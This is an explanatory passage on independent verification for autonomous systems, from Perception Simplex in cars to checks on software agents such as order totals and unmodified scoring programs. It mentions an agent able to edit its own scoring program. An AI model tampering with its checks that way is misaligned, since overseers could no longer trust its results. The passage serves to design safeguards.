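Separate software helps when the sensor data are accurate but the first program has misinterpreted them. Perception Simplex provides this kind of check, which suits a car whose neural network has overlooked a parked lorry. If the first sensor's data are false, a separate sensor helps, provided the attacker cannot falsify the data from both.

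A separate way to check the facts can help with both problems, and it is often the only option for software agents, which may have no second sensor. Examples are the shop's order total, the repository's own privacy setting and the unmodified scoring program. Each works only while nobody who gains from the error, including the agent, can control it. An order total from a dishonest shop is no more reliable than its price label, and a scoring program is no use as a check once the agent can edit it.

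Software has no independent way to check some facts. If the tenant's photographs of an undamaged flat are fake, a second AI model has no better evidence than the first, and the landlord would have to send someone to inspect it.
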